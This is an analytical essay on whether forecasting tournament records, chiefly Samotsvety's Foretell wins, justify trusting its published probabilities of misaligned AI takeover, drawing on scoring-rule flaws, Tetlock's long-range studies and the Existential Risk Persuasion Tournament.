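# Forecasting track records as grounds for trusting AI risk estimates

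## Samotsvety's tournament record and its AI risk estimates

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. These scores form a track record that anyone can check. Some forecasters with strong records have also published probabilities for questions that no tournament has resolved, including whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Other people then cite those records as a reason to believe the probabilities.

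Samotsvety is the group they cite most. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a three-person team on a public forecasting site, won the site's first two seasons, and then invited in other forecasters with good results elsewhere. In September 2022 the enlarged group put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 (AI systems with goals of their own taking control from humans) at 25%. To get from the wins to trust in that number, one needs roughly four premises:

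1. The scores show skill, as opposed to luck or a quirk of the scoring.
2. Skill on questions that resolve (receive a definite answer) within months lasts when the horizon is decades.
3. Skill on other subjects carries over to AI.
4. The record can vouch for a forecast of an event that nobody could score afterwards.

People use this argument to support a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that a track record settles whom to trust, and it needs all four premises to hold almost fully. The weak claim is that a record is one reason to give an estimate some weight, and it can stand even if each premise holds only in part.

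### The platform and its scores

Foretell, the site where Samotsvety won, was a pilot project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET wanted short-term forecasts that would bear on longer-term scenarios. Its analysts described possible versions of the world in 2025, broke each into near-term indicators, and asked the crowd to forecast the indicators. The project later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and in 2024 it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has since closed the site and left a read-only archive. The initiative reports that 3,433 people made forecasts on the site over seven seasons, and that 298 of the 409 published questions were scored.

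The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The relative Brier score subtracts the crowd's score on the same question, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the crowd.

Suppose a question asks whether a merger will close by the end of March. One forecaster says 10%, the crowd says 40%, and the merger falls through. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, the crowd's is 0.16, and the relative score is −0.15. Had the merger closed, the two scores would have been 0.81 and 0.36, and the relative score +0.45. Breaking with the crowd in this way pays on average only if the true chance is below 25%, halfway between the two forecasts. (Tournaments usually double the squared error, as the statistician David Aldous notes,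 so on most leaderboards these numbers would be twice as large.)

Aldous also shows why subtracting one forecaster's score from another's measures their relative skill. If the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it cancels, leaving only how far each forecaster was from the true probability. This holds in expectation, but over a small number of questions luck can still outweigh the difference in skill.

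Foretell calculated a forecaster's season score by adding up their relative scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, use Foretell as their example of a site where forecasters try to improve this total, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* pages of INFER (2022) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) both call the accuracy score cumulative. A decent reason to use a sum is that an average would encourage good forecasters to skip questions where the crowd is already nearly right, because a small gain would drag their average down. But a total grows with the number of questions answered. On the site's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, the forecaster in first place had −0.929 from 21 questions, while the one in third had −0.764 from a single question.

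A forecaster can even earn points by copying other people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the version of the rule that compares a forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's. If two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the question enters their average of 40%, the newcomer beats their mean score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens.

### What the team won

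Samotsvety finished first in the 2020 season with a score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team (lower scores are better). It finished first again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the "Pro Forecasters". Some of its competitors were paid in 2021, since CSET had begun paying selected forecasters that April, as Sempere reported in his *Forecasting Newsletter March 2021* (2021).

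People usually describe Samotsvety's margin over the runner-up as "twice as good". An earlier version of Samotsvety's page used the phrase "a bit more than twice as good" beside the 2021 totals. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave those totals as −2.43 for itself and −1.039 for the runner-up. They later changed, presumably because more of the season's questions had resolved, and the ratio rose from 2.3 to 3.7. For 2020 the ratio is nearly 15. None of these ratios measures how much smaller the team's errors were. Matching the crowd scores zero, so the ratio becomes very large when the runner-up barely beats the crowd. The totals also depend on how many questions each team answered. They do support the conclusion that Samotsvety beat the crowd by more than any other team did in both seasons.

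Lifland's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows twenty scored questions that closed in the first two months of 2022, which give an idea of what the team was forecasting. He beat the crowd on whether Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm (−0.188), how many leading Chinese chipmakers would come under new export controls in 2021 (−0.291), and whether Russia would invade Ukraine (−0.130). He did worse than the crowd on how many AI papers would be posted to the preprint server arXiv in the second half of 2021 (+0.072). Most of the other questions also concern technology, including start-up funding, job advertisements that ask for machine-learning skills, and the revenue of the five largest technology companies. Most questions cover a few months to a year.

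The twenty scores add up to about −1.23. Lifland lost to the crowd on six questions, mostly by very little, and four questions account for nearly three quarters of the total. An earlier list of twenty questions, which closed between October 2020 and April 2021, is even more lopsided. Its scores add up to −0.29, and a single question, on funding for facial-recognition companies, accounts for −0.27 of that. A forecaster who mostly agrees with a sensible crowd will produce a list like this whether they occasionally beat it through better judgment or just got lucky once or twice. Forty questions, several of them overlapping, aren't enough to distinguish the two very well.

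When CSET compared 16 of Foretell's early statistical questions with a simple projection of past trends, only two had broken sharply from trend. The share of software jobs that allowed remote work shot up in the pandemic, and the share of O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals fell. Those questions were Lifland's two worst results on the earlier list, at +0.146 and +0.223. Two questions are too few to support a conclusion, but AI takeover would be a very large break from trend, and these results give no particular reason to trust forecasts of such breaks.

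The rule itself is also flawed. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, and Sempere and Lawsen prove that Foretell's was not. The site averaged each forecaster's score over the time a question was open. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, on a question that will otherwise stay open for a year and resolve as "no". If the event happens, the question closes within those two weeks and the early forecast counts in full. If it doesn't, those two weeks are only a twenty-sixth of the total, so an inflated early forecast lowers the score very little. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by entering 74% at the start. Questions about whether something will happen by a given date often work this way, and the one on Ukraine did.

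Forecasters noticed the flaw in the scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment that Yagudin left on a question about antitrust suits: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". He added that a "no" was probably five years off, and that he wouldn't care by then. Sempere and Lawsen treat this as a clear case of somebody forecasting for points instead of accuracy. Every competitor faced the same rule, so the flaw doesn't explain away the wins, but a season total partly measures how well people understood the scoring.

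The team members' individual placings are not separate pieces of evidence, because the three worked together. Pineda (2020), in *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, an article on Foretell's own blog, wrote that each week they picked two questions, researched them separately, and argued over the answers for an hour on Sunday. They finished the 2020 season in fifth, sixth and seventh place, as one might expect of people who pool their reasoning. Pineda, writing after only 20 scored questions, also cautioned that Foretell was "still a long way from being able to identify superforecasters", meaning forecasters recognised for top accuracy in the Good Judgment tournaments or their successors.

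The better evidence of skill comes from outside Foretell. Good Judgment Open, another public site, reports each forecaster's average Brier score beside a median, and an average doesn't grow with the number of questions. Yagudin scored 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301, where lower is better. Forecasting skill also tends to last from one year to the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of those who earned the title of superforecaster in one year of that project, which coined the term, kept it the next. The people who joined Samotsvety later should be expected to slip somewhat, because the group chose them partly for high scores, which are partly luck. Even so, two first places and good averages on a different site are unlikely to be luck alone. The first premise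 looks sound if it means that the forecasters are clearly better than the typical participant, not that they are twice as good as anybody else.

### The AI forecasts

Lifland collected the group's AI forecasts in September 2022. Two of the questions came out of his review of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on the long-term future, and three came from the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder. Lifland worried that readers would suspect in-group bias. Several members belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that counts AI among the main dangers to humanity. He therefore worked out a separate figure for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. Samotsvety published these results:

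| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that would change the world about as profoundly as cheap machines able to replace all human labour. The estimates in the first two rows assume that no other catastrophe comes first. The 38% estimate differs from the 25% estimate because it is conditional on AGI by 2070 and includes every existential catastrophe that AI might cause, whether or not a misaligned system takes over.

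Lifland combined the forecasts by dropping the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so 20% is odds of 0.25. For forecasts of 5%, 20% and 50%, the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.236, which is a probability of 19%, while an ordinary average would give 25%. This method gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% than an ordinary average, which is one reason to drop the highest and lowest forecasts first.

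Trimming extreme forecasts can change an estimate a lot. Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London over the following month at 24 in a million without the two extreme forecasts and 3.1 in a million with them. Trimming hardly matters in the AI case, because the extremes are on opposite sides and nearly cancel; including them would raise the 25% to about 27%. However, the smaller group's 14% is based on only three of its five forecasts.

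The individual forecasts varied widely. On the takeover question, the highest forecast, expressed as odds, was about 350 times the lowest, and on catastrophe given AGI it was more than a thousand times the lowest. The forecasters differed this much even though they had been selected for accuracy, and most had read or at least skimmed the same long report, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Their records don't show which of them to believe. Trusting the aggregate of 25% means assuming that combining good forecasters cancels out their separate mistakes. That assumption is strong on tournament questions, where the mistakes are at least partly independent, but weaker if the whole group leans the same way. The drop from 25% to 14% when Lifland set aside the committed effective altruists is a small sign that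 the forecasters' backgrounds affected their estimates.

The eleven people who made these AI forecasts include the three-person team that Samotsvety credits with the Foretell wins, though it counts four individual placings for 2021, one of them by a later member, Molly Hickman. The other eight also had forecasting experience. Jared Leibowich, for example, came first out of 7,000 in a Good Judgment Open contest on the news of 2021, and Juan Cambeiro won a tournament on COVID-19 run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Eight of the eleven list Good Judgment Open scores, all between 63% and 79% of the median used for comparison. Alex Lyzhov, then a doctoral student in machine learning who forecast mainly on AI, is the only one of the eleven for whom Samotsvety's page lists no scores or placings. About five of the group had some expertise in AI.

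### Whom to trust

The best-known statement of the strong claim comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). If tournaments exist to find out whom one can trust, he wrote, then "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". Samotsvety quotes the passage on its front page, where it reads as a general endorsement, but Alexander was writing about the group's estimate of nuclear risk in London, six months before its AI forecasts came out. The London estimate covered the next month and a subject close to the geopolitics that tournaments ask about, although nuclear war is far rarer than anything they score. In the same post, Alexander reviewed the research on whether good forecasters beat subject experts and found it thin. His summary, much milder than his line about science, was that forecasters "seem around as good as experts in some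 cases".

Along with the AI forecasts, Lifland published a ranking of whose estimates of existential risk from AI he would defer to, and he put his own group, Samotsvety, second. He gave first place to individuals who seemed to him to have great judgment and had spent a very long time on the problem, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written at length on when transformative AI might arrive. He put an aggregate of superforecasters third, though he admitted he was biased in placing it below Samotsvety. He put AI experts with good judgment who had not thought much about forecasting the risk fourth, but he was least sure about their place and thought they might belong as high as second.

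He cites no tournament score among his reasons for the top places. He looks for judgment and for time spent on this particular question, and a track record can help to show only the first. He gave little weight to the forecasting site Metaculus because its points reward shallow forecasts on a great many questions, and he guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because most of them, in his view, don't regard thinking about very powerful future AI as part of their job. He makes only the weak claim, although his Foretell record is as good as anybody's and he had every incentive to make the strong one.

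## Does accuracy over months carry over to decades?

Most of the questions behind Samotsvety's record resolved within a year, while its forecast of AI takeover runs to 2100. Much less evidence exists on forecasting skill over decades than over months, mainly because a 25-year forecast takes 25 years to test.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, has scored one test of long-range forecasting. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, contrast two schools of thought. Radical sceptics expect long-range political forecasts to fail quickly, because tiny disturbances that nobody can measure well enough push complex systems off course. They think a forecaster who does well anyway has been lucky. Moderate meliorists agree that accuracy falls with time, but they expect it to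 fall slowly in some areas, where knowledgeable people keep an edge. A sceptic would therefore give a tournament record no weight on a question about 2100, while a meliorist would first want to know whether the subject is in one of those areas.

### Old forecasts

One shortcut is to score forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but could learn little from them. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, and neither of the two sources that might settle it has figures for exactly that year.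 Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. Usually there is also no simple baseline for comparison, and often nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study that aimed to score at least 400 old forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast counted as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

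### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's own questions avoid most of these problems. In 1988 and again in 1997, he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 round had 34, of whom 11 were specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes. The generalists were also highly educated. Each round covered 21 possible nuclear powers, and the 1997 round included 40 questions on borders.

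The last of these questions resolved in 2022. The table compares average Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. One always forecasts no change. The other always forecasts the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
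| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists and generalists both beat the two rules at 10 and 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that long-range forecasting is impossible. On proliferation, specialists also beat generalists. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage even at five years, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as on proliferation.

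Tetlock and colleagues openly acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small and the measures of expertise were crude. The probability scale went up in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The questions came from a calm period of history, and the researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in those years, so the evidence that specialists were good at spotting proliferators rests on three cases. The significance test also treats each country at each horizon as a separate observation, 126 in all, although a country's scores at 10 and 25 years are related.

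The specialists stayed ahead on all three sets of hard cases the researchers checked, so their lead did not come only from easy countries. The first set was the three countries that did go nuclear, the second added Iran, and the third was a longer list with Iraq, Syria and Libya.

Expertise helped on nuclear proliferation but not on border conflicts. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast (2023) suggests that this is because proliferation is technical enough for a well-read outsider to miss important things, and that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Border conflicts need less technical knowledge. Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score, because a good theory gives conditional answers. For example, the political scientist John Mearsheimer famously predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war,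 but a footnote made the prediction depend on NATO dissolving, and NATO expanded.

In their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) accept that a government would rather know what would raise or lower a risk than have a single probability, though they note that the list of possible conditions is endless. They also discuss another commentator's idea that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody sees them. Building a bomb takes a fairly well-defined set of steps, while borders change for many reasons. The reply includes new figures that fit this idea, measuring how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to cases where change happened than to cases where it didn't (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, proliferation specialists'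 scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years, a question that looks more like the ones about AI. The proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the first two periods (5% against 13%, and 11% against 18%), and they scored better because no such attack happened. For the longer periods the two groups nearly agreed, at 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100 years. Knowing which group did better up to 2022 therefore makes almost no difference to the estimate for 2097. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

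The study's main limitation for the argument about Samotsvety is that it compares specialists with generalists. None of its participants were selected for winning a tournament, and its shortest horizon is five years, longer than almost any question in Samotsvety's record. The study shows that some people can forecast some slow-moving things 25 years ahead, but it does not show whether a good record over months identifies those people.

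### Whether the same people stay ahead

Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), supports the premise better and covers a much larger set of forecasts. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, people who did better than others on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on questions outside their own field. This is very close to what the argument needs. But "short-term" in the book means one or two years and "long-term" usually means three to five, as Open Philanthropy's review points out, so the finding covers only a small part of the time to 2100.

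Within that range, accuracy fell less than people often assume. For experts, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies rose from about 15 to about 16 percentage points, and the share of the variation in outcomes they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger drop because people often cite the book for the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years. Tetlock described it that way in 2015 and added that there was no evidence of anyone predicting "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious", though his results on proliferation now provide at least some.

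The Good Judgment Project compared superforecasters with ordinary participants, though only over about a year. On a measure of how often people were on the right side of 50%, ordinary participants did about as well as chance 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, but says that nobody can know. This seems to be the best direct evidence that accuracy carries over to longer horizons, because people with strong records still had an advantage at the longest horizon measured.

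*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, which fits the Good Judgment Project's results from year to year. However, a person can forecast well on six-month questions every year for a decade without ever making a ten-year forecast.

### Accuracy by horizon on public sites

Scores on public forecasting sites don't consistently get worse as forecasts reach further ahead. Charles Dillon, writing for Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, where users write and judge their own questions. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the distant future looks easier to predict. On Metaculus, scores rose from 0.151 for forecasts under a year to 0.169 for the longest horizons.

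The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose one question asks whether a share price will rise next week and another asks whether Norway will build a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. A sensible forecaster says 50% to the first and scores 0.25 whatever happens. They say 1% to the second and score 0.0001 if Norway doesn't build one. The ten-year forecast has a much better score, but only because the question was easy. Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, does this and finds that forecasts on both sites generally got better as the resolution date approached.

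Estimates of how far ahead people can forecast depend heavily on the type of curve fitted to data like these. When niplav fitted curves to PredictionBook's forecasts, one type showed forecasts becoming no better than chance at 18 years, and another at 75 days. Tetlock and colleagues extend their own curves to a century and find that proliferation specialists would still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. That is easy to do when events are rare. At 25 years, always saying "no change" also beats always saying 50% by a wide margin.

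Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, and that this error tended to grow with the horizon. For forecasts more than five years ahead, his fitted correction multiplies the probability by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points. This would cut Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover to about 11%. But the correction turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability, and Dillon offers it only as a rough guide to which way people erred. Tetlock's forecasters didn't always err in that direction. Over 25 years, they overestimated proliferation by six percentage points and underestimated border changes by three.

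Better data will take time. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with scorable forecasts made five years before they resolved. In a later Metaculus tournament, *Forecasting Our World in Data*, people forecast the same 30 measures at horizons from one year to 100, which should allow a fairer comparison of accuracy across horizons. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament includes questions that resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute expects these to show how accuracy over short and medium horizons is related, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

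### Checking long forecasts for coherence

One can still check whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. At 1% a year, the chance of a century without the event is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance that it happens at least once is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

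Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' estimates with the formula. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25, if the risk is constant. The forecasts differed from the formula by an average of eight percentage points, and most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The researchers suggest that forecasters who followed the formula more closely were also more accurate, citing the proliferation specialists, who came closest to it. This evidence is weak, because their regression found no significant effect of expertise on the size of the gap.

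Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, which corresponds to a constant yearly rate of 1.9%. Over the 78 years from the forecast to 2100, that rate gives 78%, close to the group's forecast of 73%. A figure slightly below 78% makes sense for forecasters who don't know the true rate, because each year without AGI would be a reason to think the rate is low. The five members with weaker ties to effective altruism gave 26% within 20 years and 77% by 2100. A constant rate would give 69% by 2100, so they expected the yearly chance to rise somewhat.

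Passing this check counts in Samotsvety's favour, since many people get such sums wrong, but a forecaster with almost any view about AI could pass it. One who gave AGI a 5% chance within 20 years and an 18% chance by 2100 would also pass. Choosing between that forecaster and Samotsvety requires outcomes, and Samotsvety's 20-year forecast won't resolve until 2042 unless AGI arrives sooner.

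## Does accuracy on other subjects carry over to AI?

Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions on subjects such as mergers, export controls and technology companies' revenue. The group's estimate of AI takeover risk depends on how capable AI systems will become and whether people can control them. Someone could be very good at forecasting mergers and still have little idea about AI, so the record supports the estimate only if forecasting skill carries over from those subjects to AI.

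The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts for the next few years and for the rest of the century, and debated them for four months. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

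The median superforecaster ended up giving a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert 3%, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts need not reflect this bias, because anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would forecast the same way.

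### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile among XPT participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

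Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
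| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI has since gone far beyond these outcomes. By September 2026 it had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

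The four outcomes count more heavily against the superforecasters if they were independent. Multiplying the probabilities would then give all four happening a chance of about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If that was a single surprise, the averages in the table favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

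On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had forecast 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. A habit of expecting less change would also lead them to give a low estimate of AI risk whether or not the risk is low.

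### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against claims that good forecasters know the risk from AI is small, or that they know it's large, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to transfer. Suppose the best estimate on the evidence was 2%, the most accurate participants all said about 2%, and the rest were scattered evenly above and below. Skill would have carried over, but the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk would still be zero. To detect this kind of transfer, one would have to check whether accurate participants agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do.

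A score based on 38 questions also depends a lot on luck, which makes correlations harder to detect. If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, but only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, the expected correlation between scores and beliefs would be 0.3 × √0.1, or just under 0.1. With 169 people, it would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they gave skilled forecasters few chances to stand out. The batch due in 2030 includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

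### Groups with good records disagree

If a good record settled whom to trust, groups with good records should roughly agree. On AI risk, they don't.

| Group | Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Metaculus, as of 2022 | AI catastrophe, from a series of questions on population collapse | about 2% |
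| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over | 25% |

The questions differ, which explains some of the gap. A takeover could leave most people alive, and Samotsvety's figure assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. But this can't explain all of it. For 25% to be consistent with 0.38%, only about one takeover in 65 could end in extinction, and for it to be consistent with 2.13%, fewer than one in eleven could kill a tenth of humanity. Few people who take the idea of an AI takeover seriously think it would be so mild.

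Views on timing also explain some of the disagreement. Using almost the same definition of AGI, the XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, while Samotsvety gave 32% within 20 years. But when the superforecasters were asked to assume that AGI or something comparable arrives by 2070, their estimate of extinction rose only a little more than fourfold, to more than 1.5%. Samotsvety's estimate of existential catastrophe, on nearly the same assumption, was 38%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AGI exists, and no tournament has scored forecasters on that.

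When Samotsvety published its forecasts, a reader asked why they were ten times higher than those on Metaculus. Lifland again attributed the gap to shallow forecasting on Metaculus. Another forecaster added that Lifland was about as accurate there as the community aggregate, even though he had aimed for quantity. This is a decent reason to prefer Samotsvety's forecasts to those on Metaculus. It is a weaker reason to prefer them to the XPT's, because the XPT's superforecasters had spent four months discussing the risks with experts. A commenter on the XPT results suggested that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology, but marked both points as guesses.

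Reading can also push people in one direction. Carlsmith's report, which the group had studied together, makes a careful case for taking the danger seriously. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism" when the group discussed it, but almost everyone put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more. They may have learned something that other forecasters had missed, or been swayed by spending an unusually long time on one side's arguments.

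Some members joined Samotsvety through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. That tilt can explain at most part of the gap, because the five members with weaker ties to the movement still gave 14%, which is 37 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction and over six times their figure for mass death.

Lifland also argued that Samotsvety was better than the superforecasters. His evidence was the group's tournament wins and two forecasts that he thought the superforecasters had obviously got wrong. In one, they had given only a 14% chance to COVID-19 cases averaging more than 140,000 a day. A reader who had followed the pandemic closely agreed that the question had been easy, but objected that anyone who looks can find a few bad forecasts by a good group. Lifland replied that he had looked at the superforecasters' public page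 on perhaps 25 to 50 days, with about five forecasts up at a time, so he hadn't picked from a huge number. Two examples are still weak evidence, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 14% happen about one time in seven, and some will look obvious afterwards.

A superforecaster in the discussion conceded that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could, since nobody rewards them for studying every question in depth. He thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group in this respect, though it was less diverse and combined forecasts more crudely. The reader who objected to the examples wanted a comparison on questions chosen in advance, and Lifland said he would be excited to see such a tournament. A tournament would be a much better test than exchanging examples, although it could only cover questions that resolve reasonably soon.

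### Forecasts about AI that have resolved

Several groups have scored forecasts about AI directly, which avoids assuming that skill transfers from other subjects. In 2023, Metaculus scored the 64 yes-or-no questions about AI that had resolved on its site. The community's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. An earlier analysis of a smaller sample had put the score at 0.237 and described it as near chance. Metaculus objected that even a perfectly calibrated community would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on questions this uncertain. But an analyst at Open Philanthropy noted that the community did worse on AI than on the site's questions overall, and found that forecasters in a prize tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

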